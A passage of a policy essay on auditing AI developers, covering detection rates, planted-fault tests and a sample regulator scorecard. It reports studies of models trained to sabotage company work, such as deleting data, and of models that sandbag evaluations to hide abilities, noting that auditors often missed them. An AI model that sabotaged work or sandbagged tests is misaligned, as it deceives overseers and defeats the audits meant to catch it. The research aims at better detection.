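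The scoring was generous, because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. A regulator would not consider an audit successful if nine of its ten accusations were false. The average also combines very different detection rates for different faults. With chat alone, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. Detection also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool found more than 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from written descriptions, but a much smaller share of those learned from example conversations.

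Anthropic also tested the kind of audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless models. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. A researcher then reviewed the results for two hours and classified all five models correctly. The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged damning conversations from the other two, but these did not stand out in its summary of thousands of conversations. A regulator that reads only an auditor's summary could miss sabotage in the same way.

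These saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, so this was an easy test. It was also so small that an auditor with a q of only 0.4 would find all three about 6% of the time.

In a harder test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, the auditors mostly failed. Some AI models may "sandbag", or deliberately do badly in tests to hide a dangerous ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team prepare five models, two of which sandbagged, and do its best to fool a second team. After 160 hours, the second team had classified only one model correctly, having missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. When it was also allowed to train the models, it got two right in another 80 hours, still fewer than the 2.5 it would have averaged by tossing a coin for each model.

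| Test | What the auditors had | Planted faults found | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 agents | AI agent against a hidden goal | 42% of attempts | Not tested |
| | AI agent running many conversations | 7 of 10 | Not tested |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with chat only | 35.5% of attempts | Not tested; ten guesses allowed |
| | AI agent with its best tool | 58% of attempts | Not tested; ten guesses allowed |
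| Treutlein and colleagues | AI agent alone | 1 of 3 | None of 2 |
| | AI agent and a human | 3 of 3 | None of 2 |
| Taylor and colleagues | Human team, with access to the models' internals | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

Taylor and colleagues say that their sample is too small to estimate a detection rate, and the tests differ too much to average. The tests do show that q falls sharply when somebody tries to hide the fault, and that an auditor can look successful if nobody counts false accusations. More encouragingly, the sandbagging study found that training a model on a single correct answer from a test restored every sandbagger's full performance on that test. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so the method was poor at identifying sandbaggers. But a developer can use it to measure a model's real abilities without knowing whether the model was sandbagging.

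These faults were all inside models, but a regulator also needs to know whether auditors notice faults in a company, such as a release without a required test or an alert that staff closed too early. With a senior manager's help, the regulator could insert invented entries into the company's logs before an audit. If auditors found 16 of 20 entries, q would be estimated at 0.8, with a range of about 0.56 to 0.94. The manager would have to remove the entries afterwards so that nobody acted on a false record.

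### Objections to such a regime

The most obvious objection is cost. An AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, but the Illinois audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2% of revenue. Random checks would also take little staff time. Seventeen 90-minute oral examinations a quarter, each involving four employees, would take about 100 hours, plus preparation. Delay could cost far more, since a failed check can stop a release. That is a good reason to limit the pause to the affected work and to allow a quick appeal, as Bodkin and colleagues propose. The shortage of qualified auditors is a tighter constraint than money, and a regulator that demanded AAL-3 everywhere immediately would probably get AAL-1 work labeled as AAL-3.

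Developers also worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises or on monitored devices. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American auditing systems, including those for aircraft and for cyber security at nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where information was sensitive and claims were costly to verify. The paper therefore recommends that governments take a direct part in tests that need access to a model's internals, which could require hundreds of staff. The comparison shows what governments usually do, but it did not measure whether public auditing works better, so it doesn't establish what they should do. Secrecy about a model is no reason to hide how many checks an auditor made or how many planted faults the auditor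 found.

Audits can also end up checking only paperwork. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under an international standard for managing AI, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the standard covers whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand their work. An auditor can confirm that a company has an incident procedure without examining any incidents. Random checks of real events make this harder, and planted faults reveal when an auditor has read only the procedures, because that auditor will find none of them. Developers may still learn to prepare for the usual questions, so auditors need the freedom to change them.

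The objection with the most force is that a clean audit can reassure people falsely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer has a serious fault, and the audit would find it 32% of the time. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance of a fault is still

(0.3 × 0.68) ÷ (0.3 × 0.68 + 0.7) = 23%.

The audit has hardly changed the estimated risk, but newspapers would report that the developer had passed. If the audit had a 90% chance of finding the fault, a clean result would lower the risk from 30% to 4%. Auditors should therefore publish this detection probability, q, and the share of controls they checked with every verdict. Some readers, including politicians who want reassurance, will ignore both numbers, so a regulator shouldn't relax other safeguards after a clean audit unless the auditor has done well in tests with similar planted faults.

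### A one-page scorecard

A regulator could publish the following scorecard once a year for each developer. The figures describe an invented company.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Events on the developer's lists | 400: 12 training runs, 20 releases, 68 safety decisions and 300 incident log entries |
| Completeness of the list of training runs | 97 of 100 large computing jobs, drawn from usage records, belong to a listed run or have another documented purpose |
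| Checks made | 90, of which 60 (67%) were random |
| Failures in random checks | 6 of 60, or 10% |
| Sensitivity (q) from planted tests | 16 of 20, or 0.8, with no false accusations |
| Estimated total failures | 10% ÷ 0.8 = 12.5% of 400, or 50 |
| Failures the regulator knows of, from all sources | 20 |
| Detection rate (p) | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% |
| Median delay, start of failure to the developer's discovery | 25 days |
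| Median delay, developer's discovery to notice to the regulator | 9 days |
| Median delay, notice to repair | 30 days |
| Failures found before the deadline for preventing harm | 8 of an estimated 50, or 16% |

The three delays cover only known failures that the developer discovered first. For failures that an auditor or outsider discovered, the regulator should report the delay from the start of the failure separately. It should also set the deadlines before the year begins, for example the release date for a skipped safety test, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose deadlines that most cases met. Eight of the 20 known failures (40%) came to light in time, but the lower figure of 16% is the better guide to protection because it includes the failures that nobody found.

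The estimate of 50 failures is rough because it is based on only 60 random checks. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from the 20 known failures to about 100, so the detection rate could be as low as 20%. Uncertainty about q widens the range further. If random checks gave the same results three years in a row, the regulator could combine them and narrow the estimate to between about 30 and 75 failures a year, or a detection rate of 27% to 67%.
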